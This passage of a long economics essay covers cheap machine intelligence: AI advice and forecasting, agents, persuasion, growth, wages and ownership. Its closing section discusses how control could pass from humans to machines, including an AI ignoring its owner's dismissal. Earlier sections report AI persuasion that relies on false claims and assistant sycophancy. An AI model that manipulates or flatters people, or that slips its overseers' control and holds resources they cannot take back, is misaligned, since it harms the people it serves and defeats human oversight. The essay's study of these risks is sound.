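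Newer trials give mixed results too. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. The effects were concentrated among physicians whose decisions had the most room to change. Physicians thought the patients with access described their symptoms more clearly and understood their condition better. But those patients were less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice. Whether ignoring a doctor helps depends on the advice, since the patient may avoid an unnecessary treatment or miss one she needs.

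*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants. The deciders chose how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. They preferred ChatGPT's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they gave. This is a weak test of rationality, because keeping the money is a mistake only for someone who wanted to give it away.

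### Forecasts for firms

A company deciding whether to build a factory needs to forecast demand, prices and laws a few years ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a team of superforecasters until recently cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. A $5,000 forecast that removes a fifth of a decision's expected loss is worth buying only if that loss is above $25,000. At $5, an equally good forecast would be worth buying for any expected loss above $25.

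Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that developers of AI forecasting systems usually take a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and add a program that leads it through a long research process. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some developers combine models from several companies and have them debate the answer. Developers can also give a system only the data available at some past date, see how well it predicts what happened next, adjust it and try again, whereas a human who retook the test would remember the outcome.

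The best of these systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 they competed on 99 questions like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Chance could easily explain the summer gap. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

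On September 5, 2026, a bot also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, for the first time. Two weeks earlier, De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he had changed his mind about AI forecasters. A year before that, he had thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral, but the Metaculus scores support his view.

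A third comparison is more disputed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the machines keep improving. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute admits the problem and plans to collect new human forecasts.

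Another criticism concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, by August 11, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price they were shown. For these questions, a company could therefore look up the price instead. AI forecasts should be most useful where no market exists, which includes nearly everything a company wants to know about its own business.

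Companies also need to forecast what will happen *if* they do something, which is harder. If shops usually cut prices when sales are already falling, sales may be poor after most price cuts even if each cut helps. A system that learned only this pattern would wrongly advise against cutting prices. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that the systems probably still trail the best people.

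The institute is now testing forecasts about Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which they cannot do with a real factory. Forecasts about distant events are also hard to check, because researchers would have to wait decades for the answers.

### Agents that search and bargain

An AI agent can also act on what it learns. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms are organized the way they are largely because of the cost of using markets, including the cost of finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to do this work at very little cost. People would then do things that weren't worth the trouble before, such as asking fifty plumbers for a quote on a $90 repair.

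An agent does better when it can easily learn what its user wants. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how soon it sells, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to use agents sooner for decisions where their preferences are simple. They also think an agent could discover unspoken preferences, for example by noticing that a buyer keeps choosing houses near parks.

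If agents can do that, they could make it practical to match people in better ways. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each applicant applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no new applications. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The method requires rankings of a great many options, and few people would rank a thousand jobs themselves, but an agent could do it for them from a conversation.

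Making actions easier also causes congestion. If 1,000 people each apply for ten of 500 jobs, an employer receives 20 applications on average. If their AI agents apply for all 500, every employer receives 1,000, and no more people get hired. Employers can have machines read the applications, but an application no longer shows that the applicant especially wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may have to charge for such actions to make them informative again.

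Sellers can also respond by hiding charges where agents don't look, or by learning enough about a buyer to charge her the most she would pay. A platform can supply its own agent, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to rented bowling shoes, and have it steer customers toward whatever earns the platform most. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would benefit overall.

Some of the gains from using an agent disappear once the other side has an equally good agent. If a seller would accept $200 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $300, the side with the better agent can win more of the $100 between them, but two equally good agents may split it just as the buyer and seller would have on their own. The buyer still gains if an agent finds a bicycle that fits, even when the seller has an agent too. Cheap intelligence should therefore improve decisions more when people are searching for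 something than when they are bargaining over it.

### Better public reasoning

Governments' decisions affect more people, and they are harder to improve by giving one person a good adviser. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tools for a whole society:

- *Reliability tracking* would show how often a politician or newspaper had been right about a subject.
- *Ambient superforecasting* would let anyone ask for an expert-level probability as easily as they search the web.
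- *Automated negotiation* would have a neutral system look for a deal using information that the parties won't show each other.
- *Cheap arbitration* would settle disputes quickly, so that people could rely on agreements that are too expensive to enforce today.

These are early sketches, as Forethought says. Reliability tracking would help voters, because almost none of them have time to check what a minister predicted five years ago. But someone would have to decide which statements count as predictions and whether they came true, and politicians would fight over those decisions.

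Better machines can't remove the incentive to lie in automated negotiation. Suppose one country would accept 40% of a fishing quota and its neighbor would accept 45%, but each publicly demands 60%. A neutral system given the true figures could find a deal at once, but each government may get a larger share by telling the system it needs more than it does. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. If it isn't certain that a deal would benefit both, and both are free to walk away, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

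### Whether a computer could plan an economy

Cheap machine intelligence might let a government plan the whole economy. Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, many of whom know something useful only about their own place and time. Prices let these people cooperate without sharing what they know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing about the mine.

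The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1967 that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in less than a second. He was too optimistic about the computers of his day, but the calculation itself is no longer a great obstacle. Solving ten million simultaneous linear equations by a standard method takes roughly 10²¹ operations. A hundred thousand H100s could in theory do that in about ten seconds. A real plan would be messier, but the calculation could also take many shortcuts, since most goods need only a few of the others as inputs.

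The problem also grows with the economy. If products designed for individual users raised the number of goods from ten million to a billion, the same method would need a million times as many operations, which would take nearly four months on the same chips. Cheap intelligence would then make the planner's job harder as well as helping with it.

Hayek's argument, though, is mainly about knowledge, not calculation. Cheap intelligence can help gather some of that knowledge. Sensors can record what happens in a factory, and an agent can ask a million households what they want. But people have reasons to mislead a planner. A factory manager who expects a higher quota if she reports spare capacity will report less than she has. And some knowledge doesn't exist until people try things. Nobody knows whether customers will pay for a new kind of restaurant until somebody opens one.

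A planner could let people experiment and reward managers for honest reports, but it would then be using something like prices and competition, with a computer doing some of the arithmetic. So I think cheap computation overcomes the calculation problem raised by Lange's critics, but much of Hayek's case still holds. Planning could still expand inside companies, which already coordinate thousands of people without setting an internal price for everything. By Coase's reasoning, companies should grow if AI lowers the cost of managing more than the cost of contracting, and shrink if it lowers the cost of contracting more.

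### When people don't want better decisions

Many bad decisions have causes other than the effort of thinking, which is the only cause the argument has considered so far. Hanson and Kevin Simler argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people often act from motives they hide even from themselves. Families pay for medical care partly to show that they care about each other, and people take political positions partly to show loyalty to their friends. A family might therefore still pay for a treatment that an AI adviser found useless, to show that they care.

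Companies have for years been able to improve their forecasts cheaply with prediction markets. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets in which employees of Google, Ford and a third firm bet on business outcomes. The markets' forecasts were better than those of the firms' own experts, with up to 25% lower mean squared error. Yet few companies use them. Hanson's explanation is that managers who miss a deadline want to be able to say that nobody could have seen it coming. A market that gave the project a 10% chance of finishing on time would take away that excuse, and so would an AI forecast.

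Voters have even less reason to want accuracy. Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that people hold mistaken beliefs about economics because the mistakes do them almost no harm individually. If the wrong policy would cost a voter $5,000 and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, her expected loss from voting badly is a twentieth of a cent. Analysis that removed 80% of that loss wouldn't be worth the 50 cents it cost to run the model, let alone three minutes of her time. If the mistaken belief is also comforting, or all her friends share it, she is better off keeping it.

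This is the most serious objection to the claim that cheap intelligence would make people more rational, because it would hold even if thinking were free. It applies much more to some decisions than others. People who choose a washing machine suffer from their own mistakes, so they have a reason to take good advice. A company whose managers ignore good forecasts may lose customers to one whose managers don't, although that can take decades and is less likely to happen to a monopoly. Governments face less of this kind of competition.

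Not every voter is selfish. If a voter cared about 100 million fellow citizens as much as herself, and each stood to lose $5,000, her expected stake would be $50,000. Caplan can accept that most voters mean well and still argue that they don't check whether their favorite policy works, because they face no penalty for being wrong.

Institutions could give citizens more reason to check. Suppose a random panel of citizens made the decision, and each member had a 1 in 100 chance of changing the result. A member who stood to lose $5,000 would have an expected stake of $50, the same as that of the household choosing insurance, and analysis would again be worth $40 to her. But politicians would have to create such panels, and many politicians do well under the present system.

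### Persuasion gets cheaper too

People can also use cheap intelligence to influence other people's decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours.

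The machines seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which partners had made false claims.

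In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. ChatGPT-5.5 had no effect on giving in the lottery experiment, where its job was to help people decide. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that an AI system's instructions can matter a great deal to the person taking its advice.

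These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI systems nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot. But a company that talks to the same people every day wouldn't need the effect of one conversation to last.

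A listener could have her own AI system check each claim as it arrived, which would take her little effort if it ran automatically. This would work against simple falsehoods but help less against a misleading selection of true facts. She would also have to trust whoever supplied the checker. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

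### Shared mistakes

AI advisers have biases of their own. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Those models are long out of date, but developers still train systems partly on ratings from people, who like to be told they are right.

Errors that everyone shares can do more damage than more frequent errors that differ from person to person. If 1,001 voters answer a factual question, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right because the mistakes mostly cancel out. If they all instead adopt the answer of the same AI system, which is right 80% of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Real voters already share many mistakes, so the actual loss would be smaller. Using several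 systems would help only if they made different mistakes.

Even an unbiased system can only help people get what they want. If a city council used one to find the cheapest way to build a stadium, the council's decision would be more rational by its own standards, whether or not the city should have a stadium. Analysis sometimes changes goals indirectly. If it shows that the stadium would close a clinic, some councillors may decide they don't want the stadium after all. Others may still want it because they care more about the opening ceremony, which the system would help them plan better.

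## Growth, wages and ownership

The fastest growth forecasts assume that factories could make workers. Hanson observes that a typical factory takes only a few months to produce as much value as it cost to build. If factories could make everything needed to build and run more factories, the whole economy could double in a few months. Growth is slower now because factories need human workers, who take decades to raise. Once factories can build machines with human-level ability, he expects the world economy to double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Doubling every three months would make it sixteen times as large in a year.

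A factory's sales overstate what it adds to the economy, because it buys materials from other firms. A factory that cost $30 million and sells $10 million of goods a month, but spends $7 million a month on materials and parts, takes ten months to pay for itself, not three. A rich country's stock of machines, buildings and roads is usually worth at least three years of its output. Even if people consumed nothing and nothing wore out, that stock would take about two years to double. Hanson's doubling time of a few months therefore requires machines to get much more out of each building and tool than people do. They might, since they could work all night and wouldn't need houses or schools, but his comparison doesn't show how much more.

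### Earlier jumps in growth

Hanson also argues from history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides the human past into three periods of roughly steady growth.

| Period | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

He writes that a similar jump would make the economy double in between a week and a month, but dividing fifteen years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. His shorter times fit an earlier model better. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) estimated that the industrial economy would eventually double every 6.3 years, once the change from farming was complete. In that model, the economy would double about every two weeks in the next period.

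A second model in the same paper adds a period between farming and industry and fits the data almost as well. Its possible doubling times for the next period range from under three weeks to four years. A pattern based on two or three jumps can't narrow the range much, and in a later version of the paper Hanson wrote only that it "weakly suggests" a new period within a century.

Open Philanthropy describes the same history as one continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy has on average grown faster. Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind, but it fitted worse and predicted an infinite economy in 2004. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might not improve on an ordinary argument. That seems fair, since nobody measured the output of foragers. Still, growth has sped up enormously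 before, so a forecast can't be dismissed just because it predicts another jump.

### Shulman's version and the objections to it

Carl Shulman gets similar doubling times from the prices of particular machines. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he notes that an H100 chip costs about $30,000, which a worker on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. If the chip could do that worker's job around the clock, it would pay for itself in under two weeks. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and with good enough software each might replace several factory workers. The best solar panels already take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them. Duckweed can double in a couple of days, so physics allows much faster copying.

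The figure for chips depends on today's wages. If millions of chips competed for the same work and the price of that work fell to $2 an hour, a chip would take 15,000 hours, or about twenty months, to pay for itself. Growth could still be very fast, but its rate in the first months of a boom would not reliably predict its later rate.

Shulman answers several other objections.

**Computers have improved enormously without speeding up growth.** He replies that they could do only a small share of the economy's tasks. In the past, doubling the amount of computation raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%. He expects that as machines learn to replace people generally, each doubling of computation will come to at least double revenue. Observers could check whether revenue is becoming more responsive well before AGI arrives.

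Even if most governments refused to allow so much construction, one willing country might be enough. If the United States refused, Shulman thinks a country like the United Arab Emirates could accept, multiply its income a hundredfold and put pressure on other countries. He contrasts this with nuclear power, which many countries rejected because it offered them only somewhat cheaper electricity. But the willing country would still need chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

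**Whatever machines can't do will hold back the rest.** Shulman imagines an activity that starts as 1% of the economy and never improves, while everything else grows at least a thousandfold. He thinks people would still be at least a hundred times richer even if that activity came to take 99% of spending. Under the weak-link formula in the section on bottlenecks, unlimited output of the other 99% of the economy raises total output a hundredfold if the elasticity is 0.5, but only about sevenfold if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Shulman's argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that growth will barely change, but it doesn't guarantee a hundredfold gain.

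Some processes, such as crystal growth and pregnancy, can't be sped up by spending more money. Shulman accepts that a process like this could limit how fast the economy grows if factories couldn't do without it. He hasn't found one that would stop fast growth, since engineers can run many experiments at once, simulate some of them or use a different material.

### Much smaller estimates

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He takes about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which amounts to 4.6% of the economy. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by about 14%, productivity rises by 0.66% over the decade.

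Acemoglu estimates what AI like that of the early 2020s will do in ten years, with people still doing most of the work. Hanson estimates what happens when machines can do all of it and can build more of themselves. Both estimates could be right, because they assume different machines. Acemoglu's small figure would count against Hanson's only if AI stayed much as it was in the early 2020s.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu came closer to comparing the two sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They asked whether AI that could broadly replace human workers would raise growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year. One argument in favor is that AI workers, unlike human ones, can multiply as fast as investors can pay for them. A larger economy would also produce more ideas, so doubling the number of machines and AI workers could more than double output. They considered nine objections,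 including regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but not that anyone should be confident of it. Shulman, who recommends their paper, says growth in their models stayed low only when they made implausible assumptions about what people value.

### What a thousand years does to growth

At an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year, an economy is 2.7 times as large after fifty years, 7.2 times after a hundred and about 400 million times after a thousand.

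Holden Karnofsky takes this further in *This Can't Go On* (2021). After about 8,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Output can grow without using more matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, but it is hard to believe it could grow by that much. Karnofsky concludes that growth at the present rate must be a brief episode in history. Faster growth would have to end sooner.

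| Time to double | Years to grow 400 million-fold | Years to grow 10⁷⁰-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (2% a year) | 1,000 | 8,100 |
| 15 years | 430 | 3,500 |
| 1 year | 29 | 230 |
| 3 months | 7 | 58 |

Energy would run short long before atoms did. By Shulman's figures, the world uses roughly 10¹³ watts, and Earth could supply 800 times that, or a million watts per person. That leaves room for just under ten doublings. An economy that doubled its energy use every three months would reach the limit in two and a half years, while one whose energy use grew 2% a year would take about 340 years. The rest of the solar system offers some two billion times as much energy as Earth, but that allows only another 31 doublings, which would take less than eight years at the faster pace.

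After that, growth would depend on reaching other stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilization occupies can grow at most with the cube of the time since it set out. At that limit, the volume would be growing by 3% a year after a century and by 0.3% a year after a thousand years.

Whether growth explodes therefore matters less to someone living in 3026 than to someone living through the explosion. An economy that grew 400 million-fold in seven years and then stopped would be as large in 3026 as one that grew by 2% a year until then, but people would have had far less time to decide who owned it.

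### How wages could hold up

Hanson expects that if machines can do every task, wages will fall too low for most people to live on. Restrepo (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*, a paper on the long-run economics of AGI, by assuming that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

He also assumes that machines can do all work, including physical and social work, if they use enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

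If only people did some piece of bottleneck work, growth elsewhere would keep raising its price. Eventually it would be worth spending compute on it, however much it took. Machines therefore end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. At that point, a worker's contribution is the compute she saves, and output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *C*),

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *C* is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and *A* is how much output one unit of compute produces. (Supplementary work that machines leave to people adds another term, which doesn't grow with compute.) Doubling the compute now eventually doubles output, even with the same number of workers. A worker earns *A* times the compute needed to do her job.

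Suppose, for example, that each unit of output takes one unit of planning and one of building, and a worker can do one unit of either in a day. Without machines, a hundred workers make 50 units of output a day and earn half a unit each. Now suppose a machine needs 1 unit of compute to do a unit of planning and 3 to do a unit of building. Making a unit of output entirely by machine takes 4 units of compute, so each unit of compute is worth a quarter of a unit of output. A worker who builds saves 3 units of compute a day and so earns three quarters of a unit of output.

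| Compute per day | Output per day | Wage per worker | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 300 | 150 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 825 | 0.75 | 9% |
| 300,000 | 75,075 | 0.75 | 0.1% |

Wages rise by half and then stay at that level. Labor's share of income still falls toward zero, because everything the extra machines produce goes to their owners.

Making the machines more efficient doesn't lower the wage either. If both jobs took half as much compute, a worker would save only 1.5 units, but each unit would produce twice as much. At the costs given in the section on prices, a person whose job one H100 could do might earn no more than 93 cents an hour. But machines would also make most of what she buys, so those goods would be cheaper.

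Restrepo argues more generally that workers as a group can't end up worse off. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they earn less than that outside, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which can't happen in an efficient economy. In his model, wages can also keep growing if machines do research as well, because better technology raises the output of both people and machines. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year and ideas get harder to find at the rate that Jones considers realistic (a β of 2). Technology and wages then grow by 5% a year, and output by 15%. Wages double every fourteen years, but labor's share still goes to zero.

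### What would make wages fall

Workers can gain as a group even if many of them lose. If half the people in the example could only plan and the other half could only build, planners would save 1 unit of compute a day and earn a quarter of a unit of output. If both groups had earned half a unit before, planners' pay would have halved and builders' pay would have risen by half.

The effect on wages also depends on how fast automation happens. When compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and progress is limited by software, a new program can take over a task almost immediately. People whose work can't yet be automated earn a large premium because other work has to wait for theirs, but they lose it the day the last part of their work is automated. A surgeon's pay might therefore rise for fifteen years and then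 fall sharply within a week.

Wages can also fall for everyone if something else is scarce. Suppose land takes a tenth of income, and the total work done by people and machines rises a thousandfold while the supply of land stays fixed. In a standard model (with an elasticity of 1 between land and work), output and rent both rise about 500-fold, but wages halve. If land takes three tenths of income, wages fall to an eighth. In either case, a day's pay would rent only a thousandth as much land as before.

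Restrepo's zone without AGI fails here because its inhabitants need land to farm, and the machines' owners can outbid them for it. He replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. A higher total does little for tenants, who pay rent rather than receive it. The expanded supply matters more, since the Earth has plenty of unused desert and ocean, but after enough doublings those would be full too.

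Hanson's fear and Restrepo's optimism are therefore compatible. Wages hold up while machines make everything more plentiful, but fall once machines compete with people for something in fixed supply. If growth is as fast as Hanson expects, wages could start falling within a few years.

### Who would own the machines

Once labor's share is tiny, a person's income depends mostly on what she owns. Hanson thinks this could work out well, because the wealth of people who own land or machine-making businesses would grow about as fast as the economy. If a $1,000 investment kept up with a millionfold expansion, it would be worth $1 billion. But Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% own no stocks.

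Their essay revives the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. More hammers made workers more valuable because someone had to swing them, so wages rose and returns on capital fell. If hammers can swing themselves, extra hammers no longer help workers much, and the hammers' owners keep nearly all of the gain.

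Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. If all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. It would probably be more unequal, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, typically their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help build robots. They think the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

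Small differences in returns then compound. If two families start with equal fortunes and one fortune grows 1% a year faster, it will be 2.7 times as large as the other after a century and about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. Wars, taxes, divorces and heirs who mismanaged their money have kept this from happening so far. Poor countries could also stop catching up with rich ones, because their main advantage has been a supply of underused workers.

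Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can much more easily take a large share of income than all of it. For labor's share to reach zero while wages stay positive, people must keep adding capital forever, so the return must always cover the capital's loss of value and compensate them for waiting to consume. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware replaces it. An investor who wants 5% a year from a $30,000 chip that loses 40% of its value each year has to earn $13,500 in the first year. If returns fall below the required level, investment stops, perhaps with capital taking 60% or 70% of income.

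This is a good reason to doubt Restrepo's assumption that compute grows without limit. But old chips lose their value largely because new ones do more for the same money, so the amount of compute can keep rising even if the total value of chips doesn't. Albrecht also says that labor would become worthless if capital could replace it perfectly. But in the planning and building example, machines replace people perfectly at both tasks and workers still earn three quarters of a unit a day, with labor's share falling only because the number of machines grows.

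The two sides also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel think that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become unusually generous. Albrecht answers that as long as production still needs workers, taxing capital lowers wages because it leaves fewer machines per worker. Both could be right at different times, since the tax would hurt workers most during the transition and least once they earned little from work. This makes it hard to know when to introduce the tax.

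Zvi complains in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, that such debates rest on unstated assumptions. One is that the law will protect property as it does now, however little the owners contribute.

### Whether anyone would share

Redistribution could make everyone rich at little cost to the owners. If output per person rose a hundredfold and governments divided a tenth of it equally, everyone would receive ten times today's average income without working. Shulman points out that some governments already spend about half of national output. He therefore doesn't expect poverty as long as citizens keep some political influence or their rulers are willing to share. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and paying its returns to everyone.

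*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that citizens might lose that influence. They compare AGI to oil. A government that depends on taxes from workers and firms has a reason to provide schools, roads and courts, since these raise its revenue, while one that depends on oil can neglect its people and still pay its army. If machines did nearly all the work, every government and large company would be in the second position. Strikes would then put little pressure on them, because they would not need the strikers to return.

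Norway has a great deal of oil and one of the world's most generous welfare states. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil in 1969, so its citizens could claim the money. That suggests rules for sharing the income from AGI are easier to make before AGI does most of the work, while governments still depend on workers. But Norway still needed its people to teach, nurse and run businesses, and no country has yet had to keep its promises to citizens whose work it didn't need at all.

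### What would still be scarce

Some things stay scarce however many machines there are. If everyone's income rises a hundredfold and ten people want the same beach house, its price rises about a hundredfold and the same person gets it. The same is true of anything whose value depends on rank, such as the best seats or the most exclusive school. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the world's most beautiful beaches but not to be interested in ordinary houses around Kansas City.

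Human company is scarce in a different way, because people can sell it. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. Shulman similarly argues that a robot nanny could look after a child day and night, and do it better than any person. He adds that if incomes were equal, parents would have to work about an hour to buy an hour of someone else's time, and few would look after other people's children all day so that a stranger could look after theirs.

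Very unequal incomes would weaken that last argument, because a person who owned a million robots could hire a full household staff without working. Hanson thinks wages could rise for people who serve or entertain the rich. If people insisted on spending even a tenth of their income on human company, labor's share could never fall below a tenth, and wages would grow as fast as the economy. Restrepo's result depends on people having no such persistent preference. People already pay to watch human chess players who would lose to a program on a phone, though very few of those players make a living from it.

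## How control could pass from humans to machines

Engines already do nearly all the heavy physical work in rich countries without being in charge, but machines that did nearly all the thinking might come to be in charge, since thinking includes deciding what to do. Control could pass to them in stages: machines do most of the economy's work, then make most of its consequential decisions, and finally hold resources that people can't take back. Each stage makes the next easier to reach, but the world could stop at any of them.

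### From work to decisions

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect competition to push companies into letting AI make decisions. Once AI systems choose investments and suppliers better and faster than managers do, a company that insists on close human oversight falls behind. A person may still formally make the decision. But a manager who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and if the system is nearly always right, she will soon approve them all.

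People would probably share decisions with machines before handing those decisions over entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Such a team might win business by being more efficient, even if its work reflected human values less well than the work of people working without AI.

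People could keep making decisions themselves where delay does little harm. A court can take a month to decide an inheritance case without losing business to a faster court, but an air-defense system can't wait that long. The law could also require a human decision, but that would keep people in charge only if they had the time and knowledge to disagree with the machine.

### From decisions to final control

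Someone who delegates every decision can still have final control. A company's owner, for example, can let her chief executive run everything and still be able to dismiss him. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, considers corporations that AI systems run and people own. It notes that an owner has no natural reason to let the company's assets serve the AI's private goals. Critics worry that such corporations would lead to AIs controlling much of the economy. The paper replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere.

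Dismissing the AI works only if someone enforces it. If the AI ignored its dismissal, the owner would need a court to cancel its authority, banks to freeze its accounts and perhaps police to cut off its power. People do those jobs today, and they usually side with the legal owner. If machines did those jobs, her control would depend on whether the machines obeyed her.

People might also lose control and regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous and keep formal authority but have no real influence. It counts this loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to reverse it. If, on average, people kept control for 200 years at a time and took 50 years to regain it, they would be in control 80% of the time.

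### Foragers, farmers and machines

Hanson expects machines to dominate because of what happened in earlier transitions. He told Info-Tech Research Group that foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers, and industrialists replaced farmers. He says people from the older world should try to join the new one as best they can.

This is good evidence that a much more productive way of life spreads whether or not people want it to, but weaker evidence about who would be in charge. A farmer's daughter could join the industrial world by taking a job in a mill, but she couldn't become a machine, except perhaps through brain emulation. Farmers and industrialists also had aims of their own. Tractors replaced horses on nearly every farm in rich countries, but farmers still decided what to plant.

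In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik applies the competitive exclusion principle from ecology to humans and machines. Under this principle, two species that depend on the same limited resource can't coexist indefinitely, because the one with even a slight advantage eventually displaces the other. He infers that in the long run either humans or machines will be the most intelligent beings on the planet.

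The principle applies only to species that need the same things. People and machines would both need land and energy, but machines wouldn't need food. People are far more capable than ants and haven't displaced them, though ants have no say in where people build roads. Machines could likewise take control while people remain alive and comfortable.

### A small advantage over a thousand years

Suppose machine-run firms produce 0.1% of the world's output, and the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. If machine-run firms grow at a yearly rate *g*, they reach half of all output after

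ln(999) / ln((1 + *g*)/1.02)

years.

| Yearly growth of machine-run firms | Years to reach half of output | Share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 238 | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 708 | 95% |
| 2.5% | 1,412 | 12% |

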